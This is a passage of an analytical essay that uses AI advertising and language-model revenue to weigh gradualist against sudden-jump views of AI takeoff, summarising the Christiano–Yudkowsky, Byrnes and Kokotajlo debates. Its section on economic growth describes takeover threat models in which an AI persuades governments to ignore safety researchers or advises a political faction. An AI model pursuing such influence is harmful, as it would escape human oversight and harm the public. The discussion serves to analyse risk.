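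A conversion is a purchase or other action that the advertiser wants. The companies measured all of these gains themselves and chose which to publish. Apart from HSTU's 12.4%, the gains are about the same size as those from new models before 2022, so the methods that transformed language processing have so far brought only ordinary improvements to recommendation. This may be because older models had already extracted most of the useful information in click histories. Costs may have changed more. Kuaishou reported that OneRec cost about a tenth as much to run as its older system.

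### What Meta and Alphabet credited to AI in 2026

Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier (Meta, 2026). The company showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said investments in AI were already bringing in substantial additional ad revenue by increasing engagement, improving recommendations and making monetization more efficient (ABC Color, *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses*, 2026).

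Meta said on the call with investors that better ad models and a better understanding of users through AI contributed to an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% rise in conversions, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. An early trial on Instagram, which used large language models to work out what users like, raised one kind of conversion by 1%. That is close to the 1 or 2% that a practitioner reported in reply to Altair's question. Meta's executives gave no figure for total AI revenue.

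More conversions could explain the higher price, but "contributed to" doesn't rule out other causes, and the report doesn't give the baseline for the 15.7%. Ad prices on Meta's apps rose 24% in 2021, before any of these systems existed, so a 14% rise can be explained without a new kind of AI.

Alphabet's advertising revenue for the same quarter was $82.0 billion, of which search brought in $63.4 billion, according to ABC Color. *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that advertising revenue grew by 10.5%, although it mislabels the whole $82 billion as search revenue. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that AI was driving growth in searches, including commercial ones, and that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. Revenue still grew more slowly than in 2021, when Google's revenue from search and its other sites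 rose 43%, partly because of the recovery from the pandemic.

Alphabet's cloud business, which rents out computers and sells access to AI models, grew by 103% to $30.7 billion. That is about $15.6 billion more than a year earlier, twice the $7.8 billion that advertising added. Pichai credited demand for AI infrastructure and products, and said that many customers also wanted TPUs. Google built these chips so that it could afford to run its own speech recognition, and now outside customers pay for them.

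Advertising is also paying for much of the current AI race, though no longer for all of it. Meta, which gets almost all its income from ads, generated $32.8 billion in cash from its operations in the quarter and spent $34.9 billion on capital investment, compared with $19.2 billion in all of 2021. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion and ended the quarter with a cash shortfall of $9.1 billion. Much of this money goes into data centers that can serve both ads and general-purpose models. The link between advertising and general-purpose AI is stronger than any before 2022, because both companies now build frontier models themselves.

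### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI, which had been the main example of a laboratory without advertising, began selling ads in February 2026. Only people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

ChatGPT's ad auction resembles the one Google used in 2002. OpenAI's help page for advertisers describes a second-price auction that weights bids by relevance, and recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. The method for selecting ads is newer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* describes a language model, separate from the one that writes the answers, that turns the conversation into search queries. Software converts the queries into embeddings and finds ads with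 a similar meaning. The language model then checks whether the ads are relevant and enters suitable ones in the auction.

Suppose someone running a small agency asks about project management software, and mentions that clients must approve work and that guest accounts are too expensive. A later question about pricing would give a search engine little information. The ad model can use the earlier messages to pick a product with free guest access. OpenAI says the choice of ad doesn't affect the answer, but no outsider has confirmed this.

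OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) that its ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, meaning that income at the recent rate would total $1 billion over a year. Google earns that much from ads in a little over a day. If all of OpenAI's ad income came from clicks at $4 each, that would be 250 million clicks a year, or one click a year for every four of the billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

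Growth is fast but falls short of what the company hoped. OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to an Axios report summarized by Futurism. The 2030 figure assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 a year from each, not far below the $41 that Meta earned per daily user in 2021. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October, which suggests that many of the 100,000 tried the ads and stopped. Many advertisers also want better ways to measure results before they spend more. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about the ads' poor performance a few days before OpenAI's announcement.

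### Narrow and general revenue

Before 2023 it was easy to separate the income of narrow AI from that of general-purpose AI, because a click predictor could only predict clicks and general-purpose models earned very little. Now even the same system can be classified either way. Quartz credited "old-school machine learning" for Meta's gains in the second quarter of 2025, when conversions rose 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Meta attributes the same gains to its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which it trained at the scale of a language model.

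Li said at the time that she did not expect generative AI to be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026. Her October 2026 statement that AI was already adding substantially to ad revenue is compatible with that expectation if most of the added revenue came from recommendation models. She separately mentioned Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's general-purpose models, as a source of future income.

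Outside estimates depend on the same choice of definition. The consulting firm Madison and Wall puts AI-related advertising sales at $1 billion in 2022, $35 billion in 2025 and an expected $56 billion in 2026, according to *Behind the AI boom, a boring business is soaring with better ads*, an April 2026 New York Times article in The Star. All machine learning probably accounted for $36 billion to $107 billion of the three largest firms' ad revenue in 2021. Both estimates can be right, because the $1 billion for 2022 must leave out nearly all the click prediction that Google and Facebook were already doing. On their own, the consultants' figures misleadingly suggest that AI in advertising grew from almost nothing to a large business in three years.

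One could count revenue as coming from general-purpose AI if the model behind it can also do unrelated tasks. GEM would then be narrow, because it predicts responses to ads and cannot write an email. Google is harder to classify. Its vice president for ads told the Times that Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, helps interpret searches and judge advertisers' material, and that irrelevant ads had fallen by 40%. But Google would have sold most of its ads with its older software, so only the extra revenue is due to Gemini, and Google does not publish that figure.

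ChatGPT's ad revenue is also hard to attribute to any one system. People come for a general-purpose model, a specialized language model picks the ad, and an auction design from the early 2000s sets the price. There would be no ad revenue without the general-purpose model, but the ad model and the auction determine how much there is. Costs are hard to divide too, because a company can use the same GPUs to rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. Meta's doubled GPU order had already made this possible in 2022.

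## Does this record count in favor of the gradualist view?

Google, Facebook and Amazon sold about $355 billion of advertising in 2021, and machine learning probably accounted for 10 to 30% of it. This favors the gradualist view only if that view made it more likely than the rival view did. The best guide to what each side expected is what people said at the time.

### What people predicted

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, is a gradualist, but he did not expect deep learning to earn much. Hanson's *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016) compares it to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes, which makes for impressive demonstrations, though most of the value of pipes is in the many small ones. Hanson had heard from a computer scientist that most firms that think they want advanced AI need only cleaner data and linear regression, which fits a straight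 line to the data. He suspected that firms' losses from using expensive new methods on small problems could outweigh the gains from the few big applications.

Hanson was arguing against forecasts such as Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that about 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. If a change that large had begun, he wrote, there would be huge new revenue streams in many areas, and share prices would have risen far more. Even self-driving vehicles that replaced most drivers within a few decades would not be unusual by the standards of past automation, unless another ten jobs of that size were automated in the same period.

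He was largely right about where deep learning would pay. Choosing ads for billions of page views is one of the largest prediction problems, and few companies outside the technology industry were using AI seriously by 2021. But there was no bust. Google's advertising revenue rose from $79 billion in 2016 to $209.5 billion in 2021, and the big platforms kept moving their main traffic to larger models.

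Hanson also bet that OpenAI's GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language models…* (2020) resolved against him. According to the essay *Hyperbolic takeoff*, the median forecast on Metaculus while the bet was running was only $1 billion over four to five years. A person can therefore believe in a gradual takeoff and still expect AI to earn little for a long time, so not all gradualists predicted large revenue in any particular year.

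Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, treated low revenue as evidence about when transformative AI would arrive. In an online question session, *AMA* (Cotra 2021), Kokotajlo asked her what she would have got wrong if somebody built transformative AI in 2025. She answered that she would have put too much weight on how little revenue AI was producing and how smoothly its value seemed to be growing. She reasoned that markets are fairly efficient, so if a somewhat larger model could transform the economy, slightly smaller ones should already be earning a lot.

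Google and Facebook earned about $231 billion from ads in 2020. Cotra must have left out most of that money, either because she didn't count click prediction as the relevant kind of AI or because she thought it added little. So a careful forecaster could regard AI's income as small in 2021 and expect slower progress for that reason, while Gwern could look at the same companies a year later and say that deep learning was earning money everywhere.

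Gwern took part in Cotra's session too, after somebody quoted his view that too few people knew how to apply AI. Cotra accepted that nobody had put in the work, but inferred that it would not have been hugely profitable, or companies would have moved more programmers to it. Gwern thought the obstacle was inertia. Automating any one step gains little while people still do the steps around it by hand. Many organizations also can't restructure themselves, and he pointed out that remote work proved possible in many kinds of jobs once a pandemic forced employers to try it. His explanation fits advertising well. The auction, the web page and the billing were already automatic, so Google could plug in a better prediction without reorganizing anything.

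Later in 2021 Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any question about AI, science or technology. He suggested one bet about profits, because he thought Yudkowsky was not confident enough that "almost all AI profits" would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years. Yudkowsky replied that romantic chatbots or machine translation might well become good enough for new uses all at once. But he doubted that this would produce a visible jump in profits, and he didn't much care whether it did. Google already offered translation without earning much from it. Christiano guessed that translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow more like twofold than tenfold each year. It would seem crazy to him if somebody spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year.

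Christiano's forecast about profits was correct for advertising through 2022. Most income from AI came from ads and recommendations, which had been lucrative for years. Since Yudkowsky had declined to predict anything different, this gives little reason to favor Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question on which their forecasts differed: whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance. Christiano gave it less than 4%, and later raised this to about 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. That outcome favors Yudkowsky by a factor of at least four on the original numbers and about two on the revised ones. It isn't evidence about revenue, but it shows a skill improving faster than Christiano, the gradualist, expected.

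### Steady growth

A gradualist can point to three features of the advertising record. The income was large and came well before general AI. It grew steadily. Companies adopted machine learning quickly where it was profitable, often moving most of their traffic to a new model soon after a successful test.

The steady growth is the most interesting of these because Christiano's theory explains it. The theory says progress is smoother when somebody is selecting for usefulness. Advertising engineers do this more directly than almost anybody, since they test each change on revenue and keep the ones that raise it. Google's ad revenue grew from about $6.1 billion in 2005 to $209.5 billion in 2021, an average of about 25% a year. The change from logistic regression to deep learning left no visible break in this growth, and the published gains from new models were mostly a few percent each.

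But revenue could have been smooth even if the technology had jumped. Yudkowsky says in the comments transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano that some processes return to their trend despite any disturbance, and he gives world output as an example. Advertising budgets behave in much the same way. American companies have spent between 1% and 2.5% of GDP on ads for over 40 years. If Google had suddenly doubled the accuracy of its click predictions, advertisers would not have immediately doubled their budgets. Most of the 25% annual growth also came from gradual changes, namely more users, more phones and a shift of money from newspapers and other media.

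Smooth progress on one measure may not carry over to another. What engineers measure in a click predictor is nearly what the company sells, so a slightly better prediction brings in slightly more money. Language models did not behave like this. Gwern argued that GPT-3's error in predicting text lay close to the earlier trend, yet its abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, surprised nearly everyone. Another participant pointed out that a graph of revenue from such models would stay at zero for years and then start to rise shortly after GPT-3. Christiano answered that researchers extrapolate performance on particular tasks as well as prediction error, and that these graphs made the trend clear to people who looked. But nobody produced a 2018 forecast of what a model of GPT-3's size would be able to do.

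Advertising is good evidence that progress is gradual when a company can measure exactly what it is paid for, test thousands of small changes and earn a little from each. It's weak evidence about skills that can't be sold until they pass some threshold.

### What both sides expected

Yudkowsky thought that he and Christiano would both predict the near future by extending current trends, even though they expected very different endings. Christiano agreed this was plausible, but warned that if they did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later claim that those years had gone as he said. By the same reasoning, if both views predicted the growth of machine learning in advertising, Christiano cannot count that growth as evidence for his.

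The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one theory over another. It is the probability of the observation on the first theory divided by its probability on the second, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose that in 2005 a gradualist would have given a 95% chance that predicting clicks would become a business worth tens of billions of dollars before general AI, and a believer in a sudden jump would have given 80%. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who started at 50% for each view would end at 54% for the gradualist one. These probabilities are invented, but a figure much below 80% for the sudden-jump view is hard to defend, since search advertising was already earning billions in 2005 and click prediction needed no breakthrough.

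Yudkowsky's theory allows for systems like these. He thinks that training by gradient descent (adjusting weights a little at a time to reduce the error) can store shallow patterns much faster than evolution could write them into genes. Computers can therefore handle some domains without the deep generality that he thinks humans have and chimpanzees lack. A table of embeddings for 100 million ads is a very large store of shallow patterns. The model that uses it can't write an email or plan a delivery route, so its profits don't count against the idea that generality arrives suddenly.

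The record also lacks some things that a gradual takeoff should include. Click prediction replaced very little human labor. It probably added at most about 0.1% to world output, which is far short of Christiano's four-year doubling of output, although he would not have expected that so early.

Advertising is also unusually tolerant of mistakes. An ad with a click-through rate of 2% fails 98 times out of 100 and can still be the most profitable ad on the page. By contrast, in a 50-step job where one mistake spoils the result, software that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). If the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, it succeeds about 95% of the time. A technology could therefore keep earning more from ads for years while remaining useless for such jobs, then become useful for many of them within a short period as its error rate fell.

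One person who replied to Altair's question thought that most jobs require more reliability than AI had, and that AI research requires less, so AI might be widely used there first. Progress could then be continuous on one measure and discontinuous on another. If that is right, the economy outside the technology industry could still look much the same when AI research starts to speed up, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Christiano's.

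### Christiano's calculation

In 2023 Christiano wrote that, on the gradualist view, revenue from general AI systems will reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the discontinuity view it will be smaller, but people who hold that view rarely say by how much. He therefore assigned them a forecast that general AI's yearly economic impact just before the takeoff would be between $10 million, roughly the scale of ten people working in a basement, and $10 trillion, just short of the gradualist figure.

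He spread the probability evenly in logarithms, so that each tenfold step is equally likely. From $10 million to $10 trillion there are six such steps, and each gets one sixth. If revenue reaches $1 billion and no takeoff has happened, two of the six steps are behind us. The assigned forecast had given a probability of 1/3 to a takeoff by then and 2/3 to what actually happened. The gradualist view had been certain that revenue would get past $1 billion, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (2/3) = 3/2 in its favor. For revenue of *R* dollars a year, the general formula is

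factor = 6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ *R*)

where 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion. At $100 billion, four steps out of six have passed and the factor is 3. At $1 trillion it is 6.

Christiano compared this to two people who disagree about when the world will end. Alice says it will end at time 1, and Bob says it will end at a random time between 0 and 1. Bob's view becomes less likely with every hour the world survives, and only the end of the world can support it. Christiano thought this was simply a feature of the disagreement. He complained that believers in a fast takeoff were not admitting that the evidence had shifted against them.

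Christiano counted only "general and giant deep learning systems" and guessed that they would earn around $1 billion in 2023. The table applies his formula to advertising instead, using different shares of the $355 billion.

| What counts as AI revenue | Amount per year | Factor for the gradualist view | Someone who started at 50% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and giant systems (Christiano's guess for 2023) | $1 billion | 1.5 | 60% |
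| 1% of the three firms' ad revenue in 2021 | $3.55 billion | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10%, the low guess for machine learning | $36 billion | 2.5 | 71% |
| 30%, the high guess for machine learning | $107 billion | 3.0 | 75% |
| All of it | $355 billion | 4.1 | 81% |

The low and high guesses for how much to attribute to machine learning differ by a factor of three, but they give similar results, 2.5 and 3.0, because the forecast is spread over a logarithmic scale. Whether advertising belongs in the calculation matters much more. If it does, the gradualist view had gained a factor of 2.5 or more by 2021, but otherwise it had gained very little, since general systems were earning almost nothing.

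### Which systems should count?

Christiano acknowledged that the choice of category was the big ambiguity. He wanted a class of systems that benefit strongly from scale, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the economic value. He thought the language models of 2023 were much more general than earlier systems and benefited much more from scale, though he said this was debatable.

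Click predictors of the 2010s fail this test, because most of them did not improve much with more computing power. The newer recommendation models at Meta and Kuaishou are closer to passing, but their gains in live use are still ordinary, so doubling the computing power does not come close to doubling the revenue.

In 2021, though, Christiano had doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between the AI that leads to AGI and the rest, because the useful techniques were the same everywhere. That is in some tension with leaving out advertising two years later. A defender could say that products can differ even when they share techniques. Click predictors and chatbots both use attention, but only the chatbot shows how much human work a machine can do, which is what Christiano wanted revenue to measure.

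Advertising also fits the formula badly, even if one accepts it as AI, because the assigned forecast starts at $10 million. No one forecasting in 2005 how much click prediction would earn before general AI would have included a figure that low, since Google alone already had about $6.1 billion in ad revenue. If the range starts at $6 billion, passing $355 billion gives a factor of only about 2.2, even with all the ad revenue credited to machine learning.

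When Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" in February 2018, everyone in the debate already knew that Google and Facebook were enormous. The two companies had earned about $135 billion from ads in 2017. Anyone who now multiplies their odds by 4.1 therefore counts much of the same evidence twice. The growth from $135 billion to $355 billion justifies a factor of only 1.3.

Finally, the calculation compares only two views. A commenter noted that Christiano's factor of 1.5 also favors people who think AGI is impossible, because they too expected no takeoff by now. A less extreme view, close to the one in Hanson's 2016 essay, is that AI is an ordinary technology that will be very profitable in some industries but never cause explosive growth. This view predicts the advertising record at least as well as gradualism does. If someone gives each of the three views a probability of one third and then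 applies a factor of 3 against the sudden jump, the gradualist and ordinary-technology views both rise to 43% and the sudden jump falls to 14%, which does not show that a takeoff of any kind is coming.

### An assigned forecast

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the premise of the calculation. He expects a fast takeoff, meaning less than two years between when people widely know how AGI algorithms work and when growth becomes explosive. He doesn't think that language models are an early form of AGI. So in his view, Christiano asked how much money a certain kind of software would make, noticed that the theory of fast takeoff didn't imply an answer, and then assigned the theory a prediction spread over six orders of magnitude.

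He compared this to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law does not predict a half-life, so it would be wrong to claim that it implicitly predicts something between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to count the actual figure of about twelve years against it. Someone who wants to forecast the revenue of language models should look at what the models can do and how large their markets are.

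Christiano answered that a theory of takeoff speed has to include predictions about weaker AI. If systems other than AGI transform the world before anyone builds AGI, that is a slow takeoff, whatever happens afterward. A person who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker systems will have limited impact, perhaps below $10 trillion a year. Some amount of revenue from those systems must then lower that person's confidence, although the whole drop might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion if that is the range they doubted weaker systems would reach. The one exception he saw was a person who expects AGI so soon that weaker systems have no time to grow.

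Byrnes suggested that weaker AI might become about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press and then level off. That would be a huge change by ordinary standards, but it wouldn't alter how anybody should prepare for AGI. Christiano asked where the plateau would be, and argued that if it could be anywhere, revenue of $10 billion and then $100 billion should gradually make a low plateau less likely. If Byrnes was sure that it lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, Christiano wanted to know what principle allowed $1 trillion and ruled out $10 trillion. He also conceded that on his usual definition a fast takeoff is technically possible until AI earns around $100 trillion a year, and offered to raise the upper end of the range. That lowers the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 at $1 billion, and from 3 to 2.3 at $100 billion.

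The lower end of the range is the weaker point. Byrnes argued that it had been obvious for decades that AI could earn more than $1 billion a year without being anything like AGI. Tourists used the free translation website Babel Fish in the 1990s even though it was bad, and he had seen an estimate of $60 billion a year for the translation industry's sales. Gradualism predicts that AI will pass $1 billion, which is obvious, and that it will pass $100 trillion, which is controversial. Confirming the first prediction is almost no evidence for the second. If the range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, reaching $1 billion is no evidence for gradualism, and reaching $100 billion favors it by a factor of 2 instead of 3.

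Christiano replied that it had not been obvious to him that a model trained to imitate text could answer customers' questions, write marketing copy or help programmers. He therefore had to spread his probability over many possible limits, and each useful new task ruled some of them out. This defense is reasonable for language models but poor for advertising, because everybody in the industry could see that predicting clicks would be profitable. The public learned little about the limits of machine intelligence from Google's rising revenue.

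Another commenter defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. On Yudkowsky's theory, one kind of cognitive work can grow into full generality and another can't, and revenue doesn't show which kind a machine is doing. To change his mind, a machine would have to do something that, on his theory, the weaker kind can't do. Christiano replied that he had seen only vague descriptions of this division, and that people who believed in it had made concrete forecasts about language models and been surprised. He wanted a list of tasks that language models would never manage. His point about surprise doesn't apply to click predictors, which haven't surprised either side and which nobody has claimed are on the path to full generality.

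They also disagreed about the size of the update. Christiano thought rapidly growing revenue and investment were almost certain if deep learning would transform the world soon, and had at most a 25% chance otherwise, which gives a factor of 4. His own probability had gone from 25% to 50%. The commenter thought a factor of 4 was too small to complain about, since somebody who was very confident in a fast takeoff would still be confident afterward. Christiano replied that ten factors of two would take a person from 99.9% to 50%, so nobody can ignore a couple of them every few years. Both points are sound. A person who gives a fast takeoff 90% and accepts a factor of 4 should end at about 69%.

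### Is economic growth the right yardstick?

Kokotajlo had found only two apparent exceptions to the four-to-one pattern in past growth, but at the end of 2020 he argued that world output is a poor measure of AI's progress. In his view, the point of no return matters more, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and it could come before output speeds up. Better AI would cause both, but they may require different abilities, and each has its own delay. Using one to predict the other would require showing that the abilities arrive together and that the delays are similar. He compared forecasting AI from output to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

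Speeding up the whole economy requires designing new products, testing them, building factories and displacing companies that have already paid for theirs. Political or military takeover might take less time. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anyone, because its only determined opponents at present are a small group of researchers, and persuading governments to keep ignoring them might be enough. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers but could be an excellent adviser to a political faction.

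Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks the rest of the world could by then do little to reverse this. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo answers that, on this reading of history, the decisive events could be over before growth speeds up.

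Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff speed by whether five conditions hold before the point of no return. People would see small failures that resemble the later large ones, AI systems would differ from one another, many more people would worry about the risk, several projects would have comparable abilities, and the world would be changing fast in strange ways. These conditions don't always accompany gradual economic growth. In one of his scenarios, profitable weaker AI alarms everybody and there are plenty of warnings, but new products take years to spread, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. That is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition and a slow one by Kokotajlo's. In another, a government requisitions the country's large computing centers and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly outwits its opponents but is too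 expensive to change the economy for years, so output doubles over four years before it doubles over one, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

None of Kokotajlo's five conditions mentions revenue, so on his view the size of the ad business hardly matters, though other facts about it might. Several companies built their own models and competed with one another, which fits two of his conditions, but few people became worried about general AI because of click prediction. He also wrote that persuasion could lead to the point of no return if AI tools damage people's ability to reason together so badly that they can't deal with the risk. Ranked feeds were the closest thing to such tools before 2022. Users' political attitudes hardly changed when researchers removed the ranking from their feeds, which is mild evidence against a large effect, though a network could affect a whole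 society differently from the people in one experiment.

Christiano's use of revenue partly answers Kokotajlo's objection. He also wanted evidence sooner than growth figures could provide it, because both sides expect AI to affect total output only fairly close to the end. He thought spending might be an even better measure than revenue, since a company that uses its own AI internally pays nobody for it. *Hyperbolic takeoff* estimates that companies spent $1 billion to $10 billion on training large models in 2021, relying on Cotra's estimate that the total cost is 10 to 100 times that of the final training run. With spending in place of revenue, the formula gives a factor of 1.5 to 2, well before such models had earned much.

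### OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2023 the calculation has not needed advertising revenue, because general models earn enough by themselves. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a writer who appears to be Christiano said the biggest question was probably how large "AGI revenue" would be before transformative AI. He guessed that it was in the billions and growing by a factor of two to four each year. In a 2023 calculation, he expected it to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner.

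The revenue came faster than that. According to the forecasting organization Sage, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025. One forecaster who had guessed much too low for 2025 expected it to be $110 billion in December 2026.

Later press reports put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026) and OpenAI's near $70 billion at the end of September (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Together that is about $135 billion, more than the forecaster expected from three companies by December.

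These numbers need caution because none is audited, both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the two dates are two months apart. In August, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at just over $40 billion, and a rise of nearly $30 billion in seven weeks would be extraordinary. Annualized revenue is also much higher than what a fast-growing company earned over the past twelve months, because it is extrapolated from the latest month.

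The formula is not sensitive to errors of this size. The table shows the factor for three totals and for different versions of the assigned forecast.

| Annualized revenue | $10 million to $10 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $1 billion to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30.5 billion (three firms, December 2025) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| $105 billion (with the August figure for OpenAI) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
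| $135 billion (with the September figure) | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The result changes very little whether OpenAI's revenue was $40 billion or $70 billion. Accepting both Byrnes's point about the lower end of the range and Christiano's concession about the upper end nearly halves the result. With both adjustments, general models have moved the odds by a factor of about 1.7, which takes someone from 50% to 63%. The mathematics medal led to an update of about the same size in the opposite direction.

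Unlike revenue from click prediction, this revenue is relevant to what the two sides disagree about. People pay for these models to write, answer questions and program, which is work a person might otherwise have done, and one model can do all of these tasks. The revenue also came from an area that had earned almost nothing in 2021. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that almost all AI profits would come from areas that were already nearly as profitable, and that forecast looks weaker now than it did in 2022. How much weaker depends on how much of this revenue the two companies keep as profit after paying for computing.

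OpenAI did not do what Christiano called crazy, either. By the time Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, the company had raised and spent tens of billions of dollars, and its revenue had grown along with its costs. Christiano would have found it much harder to explain a small project that suddenly earned a fortune.

The speed is harder to interpret. Google's ad revenue took sixteen years, from 2003 to 2019, to grow from about $1.4 billion to $135 billion. If Christiano's guess for 2023 was roughly right, revenue from general models grew that much in about three. If that revenue kept quadrupling each year, it would pass $1 trillion in about a year and a half and $10 trillion in about three years. If it doubled each year, it would pass them in about three and six years. On Christiano's original range, the factor would be 6 at $1 trillion, and reaching $10 trillion would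 refute the assigned forecast. But revenue that quadrupled every year until it rivaled the world economy would leave governments only a few years to prepare, which was one of the main worries on both sides.
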